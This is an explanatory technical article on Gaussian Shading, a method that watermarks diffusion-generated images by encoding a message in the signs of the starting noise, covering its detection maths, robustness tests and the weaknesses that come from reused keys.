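# Gaussian Shading: a watermark in the starting noise of diffusion image models

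## Marking generated images before 2024

Gaussian Shading is a method for watermarking the images that diffusion models generate. It hides a message in the random noise from which the model starts, and the model's owner can later recover the message from the image. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) presented it as the first watermark for diffusion models that provably does not reduce image quality. The idea of marking the noise was about a year old by then, and the techniques for reading such a mark were older.

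### Detection and attribution

In May 2023 a verified Twitter account named Bloomberg Feed posted a synthetic picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. Several media accounts shared it, and the stock market briefly reacted. A provider with a reliable watermark could have quickly checked whether its own model had made the picture. This check is called detection, and it works even if every image carries the same message. Attribution identifies which user made the image, so the provider gives each user a different message and compares what it reads from an image with its records. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images in a machine-readable format from 2 August 2026, or from 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August.

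One could also try to recognise generated images without marking them, from traces that generators leave by accident. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) reported that the best such detector they knew of caught half of all generated images while wrongly flagging about one ordinary image in a hundred. A platform that receives a billion images a day would wrongly flag about 10 million of them. Watermarking papers usually aim for a false positive rate (the share of unmarked images that the detector reports as marked) of one in a million, at which the same platform would wrongly flag about a thousand.

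### From noise to picture

Yang and colleagues ran their tests on Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computing power. The model does most of its computation on a latent, a compressed array of numbers. An encoder network can turn an image into a latent, and a decoder network can turn a latent back into an image. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the latent for a 512 by 512 pixel image has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries, while the image has 786,432 colour values.

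To generate an image, the program first fills a latent with starting noise, random numbers drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A neural network estimates how much of the latent is noise, and the sampler, the procedure that steps from one latent to the next, uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent. This process repeats, 50 times in Yang and colleagues' tests, and then the decoder turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass.

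The text prompt steers every one of those steps, usually through a technique that goes by the name of classifier-free guidance. As *Direct Inversion* (2023) describes it, the network makes one noise estimate with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and one with an empty prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and the sampler mixes the two:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

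The guidance scale $w$ sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. At $w = 1$, the model uses only the estimate made with the prompt. Yang and colleagues generated their images at $w = 7.5$, which amplifies the prompt's influence well beyond that level.

This procedure does not check where the starting noise came from. Whoever runs the model can therefore choose the noise, as long as it resembles the Gaussian noise the network was trained on, and noise-based watermarks rely on this choice.

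### Running the sampler backwards

To read a mark in the starting noise, a detector has to recover that noise from the image. Early samplers made this impossible because they added fresh randomness at every step, so the same starting noise could produce many different images. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced DDIM, a sampler without this added randomness. With DDIM, the starting noise determines the image for a given model, prompt and settings.

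Write $z_T$ for the starting noise, $z_0$ for the clean latent, $z_t$ for the latent at step $t$ in between, and $\epsilon(z_t)$ for the network's noise estimate. A fixed schedule supplies a number $\alpha_t$ for each step, close to 1 when the latent is nearly clean and close to 0 when it is nearly all noise. DDIM first guesses the clean latent by subtracting the estimated noise and rescaling:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon(z_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

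It then puts the same noise estimate back, in the smaller proportion that belongs to the next, cleaner step:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon(z_t)$$

Inversion runs the other way. The detector encodes the picture to obtain $z_0$ and at each step puts back more noise instead of less:

$$z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon(z_t)$$

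After $T$ such steps it holds an estimate of the starting noise.

It is only an estimate because undoing a generation step exactly requires the network's noise estimate at the noisier latent $z_{t+1}$, which is unknown. Inversion uses the estimate at $z_t$ instead, which is nearly right if the steps are small. Song and colleagues tested this by inverting small photographs and regenerating them from the recovered noise. The reconstruction error fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000.

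A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the recovered noise is accurate. In *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) generated images from known noise and compared it with the noise they recovered. On a model of faces, DDIM inversion recovered the noise with a mean squared error of 0.80, where two unrelated noise arrays would differ by 2. A competing method reconstructed the faces about 1,500 times more accurately, but its noise error was higher, at 0.88. Much of the error in DDIM inversion arose in the first backward steps, closest to the clean image, and using 1,000 steps didn't fix it. Their own method cut the error to 0.24 but took 76 seconds a run instead of 1.5. These models worked directly on pixels and took no prompt, so the figures don't apply to Stable Diffusion, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee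 accurate noise there either.

A provider's detector also has to work without the prompt, because people share images without it. Yang and colleagues therefore invert with an empty prompt and a guidance scale of 1, whatever the user typed. This mismatch matters because a high guidance scale amplifies inversion errors, as *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) explains in the context of image editing. The encoder doesn't exactly undo the decoder either, and someone may have compressed or cropped the image. Even so, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) that inversion without the prompt comes close enough to the original noise to be useful, though a mark in that noise can't depend on exact values.

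### How many matching bits are enough

Suppose the mark is a string of $k$ bits, the payload. The detector extracts $k$ bits from an image and counts how many agree with the provider's string. An unmarked image contains no such string, so each bit agrees with probability one half, like a coin toss, and the number of matches $M$ follows a binomial distribution. If the detector reports every image with more than $\tau$ matches, its false positive rate is

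$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau) = P(M > \tau) = \frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{i=\tau+1}^{k}\binom{k}{i}$$

Gaussian Shading carries 256 bits in its standard setting. An unmarked image then gives 128 matches on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Requiring more than 166 matches brings the false positive rate to 0.62 in a million. (Both Fernandez and colleagues and Yang and colleagues write "at least" in the rule and "more than" in the formula. Here the difference decides whether the target is met, since "at least 166" gives 1.2 in a million.)

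The threshold of 167 matches is 65% of the payload, so a marked image can have 89 wrong bits and still pass. Shorter payloads need a higher share of matches. Fernandez and colleagues used 48 bits and needed 41 matches, or 85%, for the same target. Papers report both the true positive rate (the share of marked images that clear the threshold) and the bit accuracy (the share of payload bits recovered correctly) because a detector can do very well on the first and have a mediocre score on the second.

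All of this depends on the coin-toss assumption, which can fail. Fernandez and colleagues found that the raw bits from their extractor were biased and correlated on ordinary images, so they had to add a correction to the network's output. Yang and colleagues ran the Gaussian Shading detector on 50,000 unmarked photographs, and their supplement shows measured false-positive rates close to the formula's. This supports the formula, but 50,000 images are too few to confirm a rate of one in a million directly, so that figure still depends on the formula.

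Attribution needs a stricter threshold. With $N$ users the detector compares the extracted bits with $N$ different strings, and each comparison is another chance for an accidental match:

$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau, N) = 1 - \bigl(1-\mathrm{FPR}(\tau)\bigr)^N \approx N \cdot \mathrm{FPR}(\tau)$$

The approximation holds while the product is small. If a provider with a million users kept the threshold at 166 matching bits, nearly half of all unmarked images would match some user. To keep the overall false positive rate at one in a million, a provider must require more than 175 of the 256 bits to match for a thousand users and more than 183 for a million, which is a modest increase.

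### Where earlier methods put the mark

The oldest approach adds the mark to the finished image. The watermarks that shipped with Stable Diffusion work this way. Two of them, DwtDct and DwtDctSvd, slightly alter chosen frequency components of the image, and a third, RivaGAN, uses a neural network to embed the mark. These methods work with any generator. But because the marking is a separate step after generation, anyone with an open model can disable it by commenting out one line of source code, as Fernandez and colleagues pointed out.

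Stable Signature, Fernandez and colleagues' own method, puts the mark in the decoder. They first train an extractor network to read 48-bit messages from images, including cropped and compressed ones. Then they fine-tune the latent diffusion model's decoder until the extractor reads the same chosen message from every image it produces. A second term in the training objective keeps the images close to the original decoder's output. Fine-tuning takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 images. Because the mark is in the weights, it can't be removed by deleting a line of code. Each new message requires another round of fine-tuning, so tracing images to users requires a separate decoder for each user. In their tests with 100,000 users, the method never attributed an image to the wrong user. It identified the right one for 98% of unedited images and for 40% of images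 that had been cropped, brightened and compressed.

Tree-Ring, from Wen and colleagues, marks the starting noise and leaves the picture and the model unchanged. It takes the noise's Fourier transform, which rewrites the array as a sum of waves, and overwrites the coefficients in a disc around the lowest frequencies with a fixed pattern, the key. It then reverses the transform, and the model generates an image from the result as usual. The detector inverts the image, applies the Fourier transform again and measures how far the disc is from the key. There are no payload bits to count, so the test differs from the binomial one. Wen and colleagues assume that inverting an unmarked image gives Gaussian noise, and use this to calculate the probability that a distance this small would arise by chance.

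The Fourier transform helps because rotating a picture also rotates its transform, so a key made of concentric rings, each with a constant value, looks the same after rotation. Wen and colleagues found that this holds even when the rings are in the noise and the finished picture is rotated.

Yang and colleagues compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table gives the share of marked images each detector found at a false positive rate of one in a million.

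| Method | Unedited | JPEG, quality 25 | Gaussian blur | Gaussian noise | Brightness × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDct | 0.866 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.364 | 0.124 |
| DwtDctSvd | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.432 | 0.884 | 0.074 |
| RivaGAN | 0.963 | 0.214 | 0.316 | 0.535 | 0.386 |
| Stable Signature | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.404 | 0.849 |
| Tree-Ring | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.077 | 0.092 |

These measurements come from a competitor, and the edits are severe. Fernandez and colleagues had tested Stable Signature with much milder compression and brightening, and Yang and colleagues ran Tree-Ring with a random key instead of the rings. Still, heavy compression and blur destroy fine texture, which removes most marks added to the pixels or by the decoder. They barely affect a mark in the starting noise, because that noise shapes the layout of the whole scene. Tree-Ring is vulnerable to added noise and extreme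 brightness.

Tree-Ring's deeper problem is that its key changes the distribution of the starting noise. Wen and colleagues tried a key made entirely of zeros, which tolerates shifts and crops but, by their own description, departs severely from the Gaussian distribution. A key with one constant value along each ring departs less, although real noise would vary along the ring. Drawing every entry of the key at random from a Gaussian makes any single marked latent look ordinary. But the provider uses the same draw for every image, so those coefficients stay the same across a large collection, whereas in real noise they would vary.

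Tree-Ring reduces image quality only slightly. In Yang and colleagues' test, FID, a standard score for how far a set of generated images lies from real photographs (lower is better), was 25.43 with Tree-Ring and 25.23 without a mark. The difference is statistically significant, but few users would notice it. The mark's regularity matters more, because an attacker who averages many marked images can begin to isolate what they share, as *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) points out. According to the same paper, Tree-Ring also has trouble telling different keys apart, so a provider can use only a few of them, which is enough for detection but far too few to give each of a million users a key.

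Tree-Ring had shown that a mark in the starting noise could survive generation, distortion of the image and an imperfect inversion. At the end of 2023, it was still unclear whether the noise could carry a message long enough to identify a user and still be Gaussian.

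## April 2024: how Gaussian Shading writes and reads its mark

Yang and colleagues let the message set only the sign of each noise value and chose its size at random. A standard Gaussian is symmetric around zero, so if the signs look like coin tosses, the latent looks like ordinary noise. The method needs no training and leaves the model unchanged.

### Writing the message

In the standard setting, the payload is 256 bits, arranged as a 4 × 8 × 8 block. The latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries, so it holds 64 copies of the block. A working implementation based on the original code, ISP RAS's *Source code for wibench.algorithms.gaussian_shading.wrapper*, tiles these copies side by side. This spaces the copies of each bit eight entries apart across the latent, so damage to one region of the picture destroys some copies of every bit but leaves others intact.

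Gaussian Shading then encrypts the copied bits with ChaCha20, a standard stream cipher. ChaCha20 uses a secret key and a nonce (a number used only once) to generate a keystream of 16,384 random-looking bits, and it flips each copied bit whose corresponding keystream bit is 1. For example, if the keystream bits for four copies of a payload bit 1 are 0, 1, 1, 0, the copies become 1, 0, 0, 1. Encrypting after copying hides the repetition, which would otherwise show up as a regular pattern of signs.

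The encrypted bits then choose the noise. In the general scheme each latent entry carries $l$ encrypted bits, which together form a whole number $i$ between 0 and $2^l - 1$. Yang and colleagues cut the Gaussian into $2^l$ slices of equal probability and draw the entry's value from slice $i$. To do so they draw a random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$z = \mathrm{ppf}\!\left(\frac{u+i}{2^l}\right)$$

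where ppf is the Gaussian quantile function: $\mathrm{ppf}(p)$ is the value that a Gaussian draw falls below with probability $p$. In the standard setting $l = 1$, and the two slices are the negative and the positive numbers. With $u = 0.3$, an encrypted bit of 1 gives $\mathrm{ppf}(0.65) \approx 0.39$ and an encrypted bit of 0 gives $\mathrm{ppf}(0.15) \approx -1.04$.

Within its slice, a value follows the Gaussian density $f(z)$ scaled up by $2^l$, since the slice holds only $1/2^l$ of the total probability. If every $i$ is equally likely, averaging over them cancels the scaling:

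$$p(z) = \sum_{i=0}^{2^l-1} p(z \mid i)\,\frac{1}{2^l} = 2^l f(z)\cdot\frac{1}{2^l} = f(z)$$

Each $z$ lies in exactly one slice, so the sum has only one nonzero term. Each entry on its own is therefore exactly Gaussian as long as the encrypted bits are uniform. The cipher and the provider's handling of its keys determine whether a whole latent, or a collection of latents, looks like ordinary noise. The model then generates the image as usual.

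### Reading it back

The detector encodes the image into a latent, runs DDIM inversion with an empty prompt, and finds the slice each recovered value falls into:

$$i = \lfloor 2^l \cdot \mathrm{cdf}(z) \rfloor$$

Here cdf is the inverse of ppf, and the brackets round down. For $l = 1$ this only checks whether the value is positive. The detector then regenerates the keystream from the key and nonce, undoes the flips, and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. A tie counts as 0.

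The scheme reads only the sign of each value, so it tolerates poor inversion. An error of 0.5 toward zero changes the −1.04 from the example to −0.54, which still gives the correct bit, but it changes the 0.39 to −0.11, which gives the wrong one. About 38% of Gaussian values lie within 0.5 of zero, so sign errors are common and the vote has to correct them.

Suppose inversion gets 30% of the signs wrong, independently of each other. Among the 64 copies of a payload bit, an average of 19.2 votes are then wrong, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The bit is misread only if about 32 or more votes are wrong. Under the binomial distribution, this has a probability of roughly 0.04%, or about one misread bit in every nine images. At a sign error rate of 40%, about 5% of the payload bits are misread.

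These rates are realistic. In *OSI*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) measured the raw signs on Stable Diffusion 2.1 before any voting. After inversion, 14% of the signs were wrong on unedited images, and an average of 34% were wrong across nine kinds of damage. When they skipped inversion on unedited images and read the signs straight from the encoder's output, voting still recovered over 98% of the payload bits.

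The paper's figures also allow a check on the assumption that sign errors are independent. Blanking out a large part of each image made 38% of the signs wrong. Independent errors at that rate would leave 96.9% of payload bits correct, and the measured figure was 96.5%. Multiplying the brightness by six made only 30% of the signs wrong, which should leave 99.9% of payload bits correct, but the measured figure was 95.4%. This is likely because brightening damages some pictures much more than others. A dark picture survives it, but a light one turns mostly white, so most copies of a bit can fail together.

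### The 2024 tests

Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 images per method on each of three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.4, 2.0 and 2.1) and damaged them in nine ways. At a false positive rate of one in a million, Gaussian Shading's detector found 99.6 to 99.8% of the damaged images, depending on the version, while Tree-Ring's found about 90%. Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy was 99.99% on unedited images and about 97% on damaged ones. The paper's supplement breaks the results down by type of damage, and the figures below are for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

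| Damage | Gaussian Shading: images detected | Gaussian Shading: bit accuracy | Stable Signature: bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.789 |
| Random crop, 60% | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| Random drop, 80% | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.974 |
| Gaussian blur, radius 4 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.411 |
| Median filter, size 7 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.659 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.959 | 0.777 |
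| Salt-and-pepper noise, 5% | 0.997 | 0.939 | 0.714 |
| Shrink to 25% and restore | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.518 |
| Brightness × 6 | 0.979 | 0.953 | 0.920 |

Brightness changes caused the most missed detections, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, caused the most bit errors. As Yang and colleagues made each kind of damage stronger, accuracy fell sharply for cropping and Gaussian noise. For the other seven kinds, it stayed around 80% even at high strengths, above the 65% that detection requires.

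Stable Signature read its bits more accurately than Gaussian Shading after cropping and dropping, but it carried only 48 bits, compared with Gaussian Shading's 256, because a 256-bit version of its extractor failed to train. RivaGAN carried its maximum of 32. The longer payload puts Gaussian Shading at a disadvantage in bit accuracy because it leaves room for fewer copies. With a 64-bit payload, Gaussian Shading recovered 99.8% of its bits after cropping and 99.9% after dropping, compared with 98.8% and 97.4% for Stable Signature.

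When detection rates are compared, the imbalance in message length favors Gaussian Shading instead, because a longer message gives the detector more evidence. At a false positive rate of one in a million, a 32-bit message needs 30 matching bits, or 94%. On cropped images, RivaGAN read 97.4% of its bits correctly but missed 11% of the images, while Gaussian Shading read 96.7% and missed none. This advantage is real, but the gap in detection rates is weak evidence of how well each method protects a single bit.

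To test attribution, Yang and colleagues had 1,000 simulated users make ten images each and searched for each image's best match among a million users' strings. They report almost perfect tracing for seven of the nine kinds of damage. Tracing was least accurate after brightness changes, at 95.5%. They say that having two images from the same user would raise the chance of tracing that user above 99%, which assumes that failures on the two images are unrelated.

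They also passed images through neural compressors, networks that squeeze an image into a short code and rebuild it. Gaussian Shading held up much better than Stable Signature. In a later test by Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), reported in *GaussMarker*, Gaussian Shading kept a bit accuracy of 98% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 after two such compressors, and Stable Signature fell to about 68%. Chen and colleagues used six compressors at their strongest settings and measured 94 to 95% for Gaussian Shading.

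### Capacity against robustness

A provider can fit a longer payload into the same latent by making fewer copies or by cutting the Gaussian into more slices. Yang and colleagues tried both on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Payload (bits) | Copies | Bits per latent entry | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 256 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 64 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.877 |
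| 4,096 | 4 | 1 | 0.941 | 0.730 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 4 | 0.881 | 0.733 |

At 1,024 bits, using more slices lowers accuracy on damaged images, even with more copies. Two slices with 16 copies give 88% accuracy, while 16 slices with 64 copies give only 73%. With 16 slices, the ones next to zero are just 0.16 wide, so a small inversion error pushes a value into the neighbouring slice.

An accuracy of 73% is nearly useless for reading an unknown message, but detection hardly suffers, because a detector that knows which string to look for can combine all the weak evidence. The copies are there to make the message readable, and they made almost no difference to detection in Chen and colleagues' retest. The share of damaged images detected was 99.7% with 64 copies, 99.7% with four and 99.8% with no copying. Without copying, two thirds of the 16,384 bits were right, and among that many bits even a 52%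 match is too high to be chance.

### When the pixels move

None of the nine tests rotates the image, and the cropping test is probably easier for the watermark to survive than an ordinary crop. Yang and colleagues describe it only as a random crop of 60% of the area. Li (2026), in *RAIN*, repeats the same set of tests and labels this one "crop/mask", which suggests that the kept part stays in place and the rest turns black. An ordinary crop leaves a smaller image with no black border, which a detector then has to enlarge to the model's input size, and this moves the pixels.

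Moved pixels are a serious problem for this scheme because of the encryption. Each latent entry has its own keystream bit, so a sign that ends up in the wrong position is decrypted with the wrong bit, and the result is random. The 64 copies don't help, because they all decrypt to noise. *GaussMarker* reports that Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy on Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 54% after a crop to 75% followed by rescaling, and 51% after a 75° rotation. The detector found only 8% of the cropped images and 2% of the rotated ones, even with a lenient threshold that allowed one false positive in a hundred.

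Small movements of the image also make the mark harder to detect. Li and colleagues report that a 3° rotation lowers detection from 100% to 64%. This rotation moves the middle of each edge by about 13 pixels, or nearly two latent entries.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) reports the same difference between masking part of an image and moving its contents, for a related watermark that also writes its bits into the signs. Cropping with black padding corrupted about 16.7% of the signs, while cropping and resizing brought the error close to 50%, at which point nothing can be decoded. The 97% accuracy after "cropping" in the 2024 tests therefore doesn't show that Gaussian Shading survives the way most people crop a picture.

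Li and colleagues address this with a network that restores the original sign pattern from a rotated or cropped one. It brings bit accuracy back to 99.8% after the rotation and 100% after the crop. But the network learns only one sign pattern, so every image from the model must start from it, whereas a fresh keystream gives each image its own. A detector for the original scheme could try many rotations and scales, but this would require more computation and a stricter threshold.

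### Retests and faster detectors

Later groups have got much the same results as Yang and colleagues on the original nine kinds of damage. Chen and colleagues measured a bit accuracy of 97.3% on damaged images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Qian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ShapeMark*, measured 97.6% and a detection rate of 99.3%, with ten inversion steps instead of 50. Li's figures for 50-step inversion average 96.2%.

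Li's experiment also tests the false positive rate more directly than the original check on 50,000 photographs. Li compared unmarked images with stored watermarks a million times under each of ten conditions (unedited and nine kinds of damage). Ordinary inversion produced seven false matches in total. The binomial formula predicts between 6 and 12, depending on whether exactly 166 matching bits count as a pass.

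The main practical drawback is the inversion, which runs a large network 50 times for every image. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a single pass. They reasoned that the detector needs only the signs of the noise values, so recovering the exact values is unnecessary. They generated about 72,000 images from known noise and fine-tuned copies of the encoder and the diffusion network to predict the signs directly. Reading one image took 0.06 seconds instead of 1.52, and bit accuracy on damaged images rose from 97.3% to 99.4%. More than half of that gain came from training on distorted images, including blurred, resized and cropped ones; without them, accuracy was 98.1%. The training takes about 15 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors, and a provider has to repeat it for each new model.

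Li trained two small networks with 15 million parameters in total, compared with 866 million for OSI. Not counting the encoder, they need about a 47th of OSI's computation. In Li's own comparison, they averaged 96.2% accuracy on damaged images, level with 50-step inversion, while OSI reached 98.7%. A platform that has to screen every upload might accept the lower accuracy, and could send doubtful cases to a slower detector.

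ShapeMark changes how the mark is written as well as how it is read. Qian and colleagues argue that storing a message in the signs of the noise values is fragile because so many of the values lie close to zero. They sort the 16,384 values by size into four classes, form groups that contain one block of 64 values from each class, and encode four bits in the order of the blocks within each group. A small error in one value rarely changes which class a block appears to come from. In their tests on damaged images, ShapeMark detected 99.9% of the images and recovered 98.7% of 256 bits, about one percentage point more than Gaussian Shading, which had left little room for improvement on these kinds of damage.

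Chen and colleagues found that Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy on damaged images dropped to 93.1% on SDXL and 85.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, two newer models that make larger images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Gaussian noise alone lowered it to 72.5%. Part of the drop comes from how they set up the test. They kept 64 copies of each bit, so the larger latents carried 1,024 bits on SDXL and 4,096 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, instead of 256. A provider that needs only 256 bits could make many more copies of each. But the raw signs were also harder to recover. After damage, 39% were wrong on SDXL and 42% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 34% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. OSI, retrained for each model, raised the bit accuracy to 97.9% on SDXL and 95.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

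The method works only with samplers that add no fresh randomness during generation. Yang and colleagues tested five of them, including DDIM, and accuracy on damaged images stayed between 96% and 97%. They inverted with DDIM whichever sampler had made the image, which works because all five approximate the same equation. The choice of sampler matters more on SDXL, where Chen and colleagues recovered 85% of the raw signs from unedited images generated with DDIM and 78% from those generated with DPM-Solver, the sampler Yang and colleagues used in their main tests. When Chen and colleagues also inverted with DPM-Solver, recovery fell to 66%.

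## 2024 to 2026: the proof of lossless performance and the problem of reused keys

Yang and colleagues claimed that Gaussian Shading is robust, and they also offered a proof of lossless performance, meaning that no efficient test can tell a marked image from an unmarked one. The proof works for a single image, but a provider makes millions, possibly all with the same key.

### The proof

Yang and colleagues adapted their definition from steganography, the study of hiding messages in innocent-looking data. It involves a tester, a program that receives an image and outputs 1 if it judges the image to be marked. The tester may choose the payload but doesn't know the key. Its running time must be polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length $\rho$. Write $X^s$ for a marked image and $X$ for an ordinary one from the same model. The watermark is lossless if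 every such tester $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies

$$\bigl|\Pr[\mathcal{A}(X^s)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{A}(X)=1]\bigr| < \mathrm{negl}(\rho)$$

where $\mathrm{negl}(\rho)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $\rho$.

The proof is a reduction. To make a marked image, the provider uses encrypted bits to set the signs of the starting noise, then turns the noise into a picture. With truly random bits, the same procedure produces an ordinary image, because each sign in ordinary Gaussian noise is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. If a tester could tell the two kinds of image apart, someone could find out whether a string of bits came from ChaCha20 or was truly random by running it through the procedure and giving the tester the picture. Cryptographers know of no efficient way to make that distinction, and if ChaCha20 is as secure as they believe, no efficient tester exists.

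The proof covers every quality score that a computer can efficiently calculate from one image, since a score that was systematically lower for marked images could be used to distinguish them from unmarked ones. It works for any diffusion model, but it requires a random, secret key and a tester who sees only one image made with that key.

Yang and colleagues also generated ten groups of 5,000 images with the mark and ten without. The average FID was 25.20 with the mark and 25.23 without, which gives a t-value of 0.36, far below the 2.10 needed for statistical significance. Given the scatter between groups, the test would have detected a difference of about 0.2. CLIP-Score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, was also nearly identical.

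### One key, many images

In October 2024, Gunn, Zhao and Song objected in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* that the proof covers only a single image. FID is measured over a whole set of images, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the watermark leaves it unchanged. They added that, judging by the published code, the FID experiment used a new key for every image. They thought a real provider would reuse one key, so they tested Gaussian Shading with a single key.

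If the key, nonce and payload stay the same, so does the keystream. All 16,384 values in the starting noise then have the same signs in every image, and only their sizes change. Two ordinary starting noises have a correlation of about zero, while two that share all their signs have a correlation of $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. The starting noise shapes the layout of the scene, so the images resemble each other. When Gunn and colleagues repeatedly asked for a rose breaking through a cube of ice, the flower was in the same place every time. This lack of variety matters to users, who often generate several images from one prompt and keep the best.

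Gunn and colleagues measured an FID of 69.9 for the marked images and 63.5 for unmarked ones on a set of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. They also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. Without the key, it learned to recognise the mark perfectly in images it hadn't seen. Even when the marked images rotated among ten keys, the classifier quickly did much better than chance.

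Later tests have also found a loss of variety. In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) generated 60 images for each of 60 prompts with a fixed key and measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. Gaussian Shading lowered the score by 9.1%, while Tree-Ring left it almost unchanged. Yossef and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their result agrees with the earlier ones.

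The evidence on FID is less consistent. The gap between 69.9 and 63.5 comes from a comparison with other images by the same model. When Gunn and colleagues compared the images with real photographs instead, the gap was much smaller, 77.9 against 76.4. In 2025, Yang and colleagues repeated their own test with a fixed key and got 25.15, slightly better than the 25.23 for unmarked images. They list Gaussian Shading among the methods that significantly affect the model's performance, but the t-value in their table is 1.0, which isn't significant. FID pools images from many prompts, so it can easily miss repetition within one prompt.

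Yang and colleagues' other check in 2025 showed that reusing a key changes the distribution of the noise. They drew 80,000 Gaussian Shading latents with the same key and message and ran five standard tests of whether the values followed a Gaussian distribution, and the latents failed all five.

### A fresh nonce and its cost

The 2024 paper said only that the method requires proper key management. According to *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024), this led several later studies to test Gaussian Shading with a repeated key and nonce, although the original code draws new ones for each image.

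*Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Thietke, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proved lossless performance for many images. The proof uses a stricter cryptographic game in which an attacker first requests any number of marked images, choosing the message and nonce for each. The attacker then submits one more message and nonce, receives either an image marked with them or an ordinary image, and must tell which it is. If the attacker never repeats a nonce, this again requires recognising ChaCha20 output under an unknown key, so the chance of a correct answer differs only negligibly from one half.

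If nonces can repeat, the attacker wins easily. It requests one image, submits the same message and nonce again, inverts both images and compares the signs. This works even though inversion is imperfect. Chen and colleagues found that inversion got 14% of the signs wrong on unedited images. If those errors are independent, two images with the same sign pattern will still agree in about 76% of the 16,384 positions, while unrelated images agree in 50%, and that gap is too large to be chance.

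Giving each user a different payload doesn't hide a reused keystream either. The signs of two users' latents agree exactly where their payloads have the same bit. Because the scheme tiles 64 copies of the payload across the latent, this pattern repeats in a regular grid.

Thietke and colleagues also measured the effect on the images, using Stable Diffusion 2.1. They calculated LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, between images made from the same prompt.

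| Setting | FID against photographs (lower is better) | LPIPS (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 66.75 | 0.630 |
| Same key, new nonce for each image | 66.65 | 0.627 |
| Same key, same nonce | 68.97 | 0.547 |

A new nonce for each image therefore restores both the guarantee and the variety. But the detector needs the right nonce to decrypt the message, and a picture found on the internet doesn't come with one. In ordinary encrypted communication, the sender attaches the nonce unencrypted. Here the nonce would have to be repeated to survive compression and blurring, and unencrypted copies would create a detectable pattern in the signs. So the provider has to store the nonce of every image it has made and try them all.

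Storing the nonces is a smaller problem than checking an image against them. A ChaCha20 nonce takes 12 bytes, so a billion of them fill 12 gigabytes. To check one image against them all, the provider needs to invert the image only once, but it has to generate a 2-kilobyte keystream for each nonce, which adds up to about two terabytes.

The provider needs a stricter threshold when it tries many nonces, just as it does when it tries many users. If it has recorded which user each nonce belongs to, it makes one comparison per nonce. To keep the overall false positive rate at one in a million with a billion nonces, it must then require more than 190 of the 256 bits to match. Images watermarked with Gaussian Shading usually meet that threshold even when damaged, so the main burden is the computation.

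### The PRC watermark

Gunn and colleagues wanted a watermark that needs only one key and no record of nonces. They aimed for undetectability, which means that no efficient test can distinguish marked from unmarked images without the key, even if the tester sees many images and chooses the prompts along the way. Undetectability protects the quality of single images, and also FID and measures of variety.

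Their method chooses the signs with a pseudorandom error-correcting code, or PRC, a construction that Christ and Gunn had introduced shortly before. The secret key contains a list of parity checks, nearly 16,000 in the main experiments. Each check covers three positions in the latent whose bits must add up to an even number. To mark an image, the provider picks a random bit string that passes every check, flips about 2% of its bits at random and combines the result with a fixed secret mask to get the sign pattern. The sizes of the values come from ordinary Gaussian noise, as in Gaussian Shading.

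The random choices give every image a new sign pattern under the same key. The detector inverts the image, removes the mask and counts the checks that hold. A marked image passes more checks than an unmarked one, which passes about half. The string can also carry a payload, which was 512 bits in most of Gunn and colleagues' experiments.

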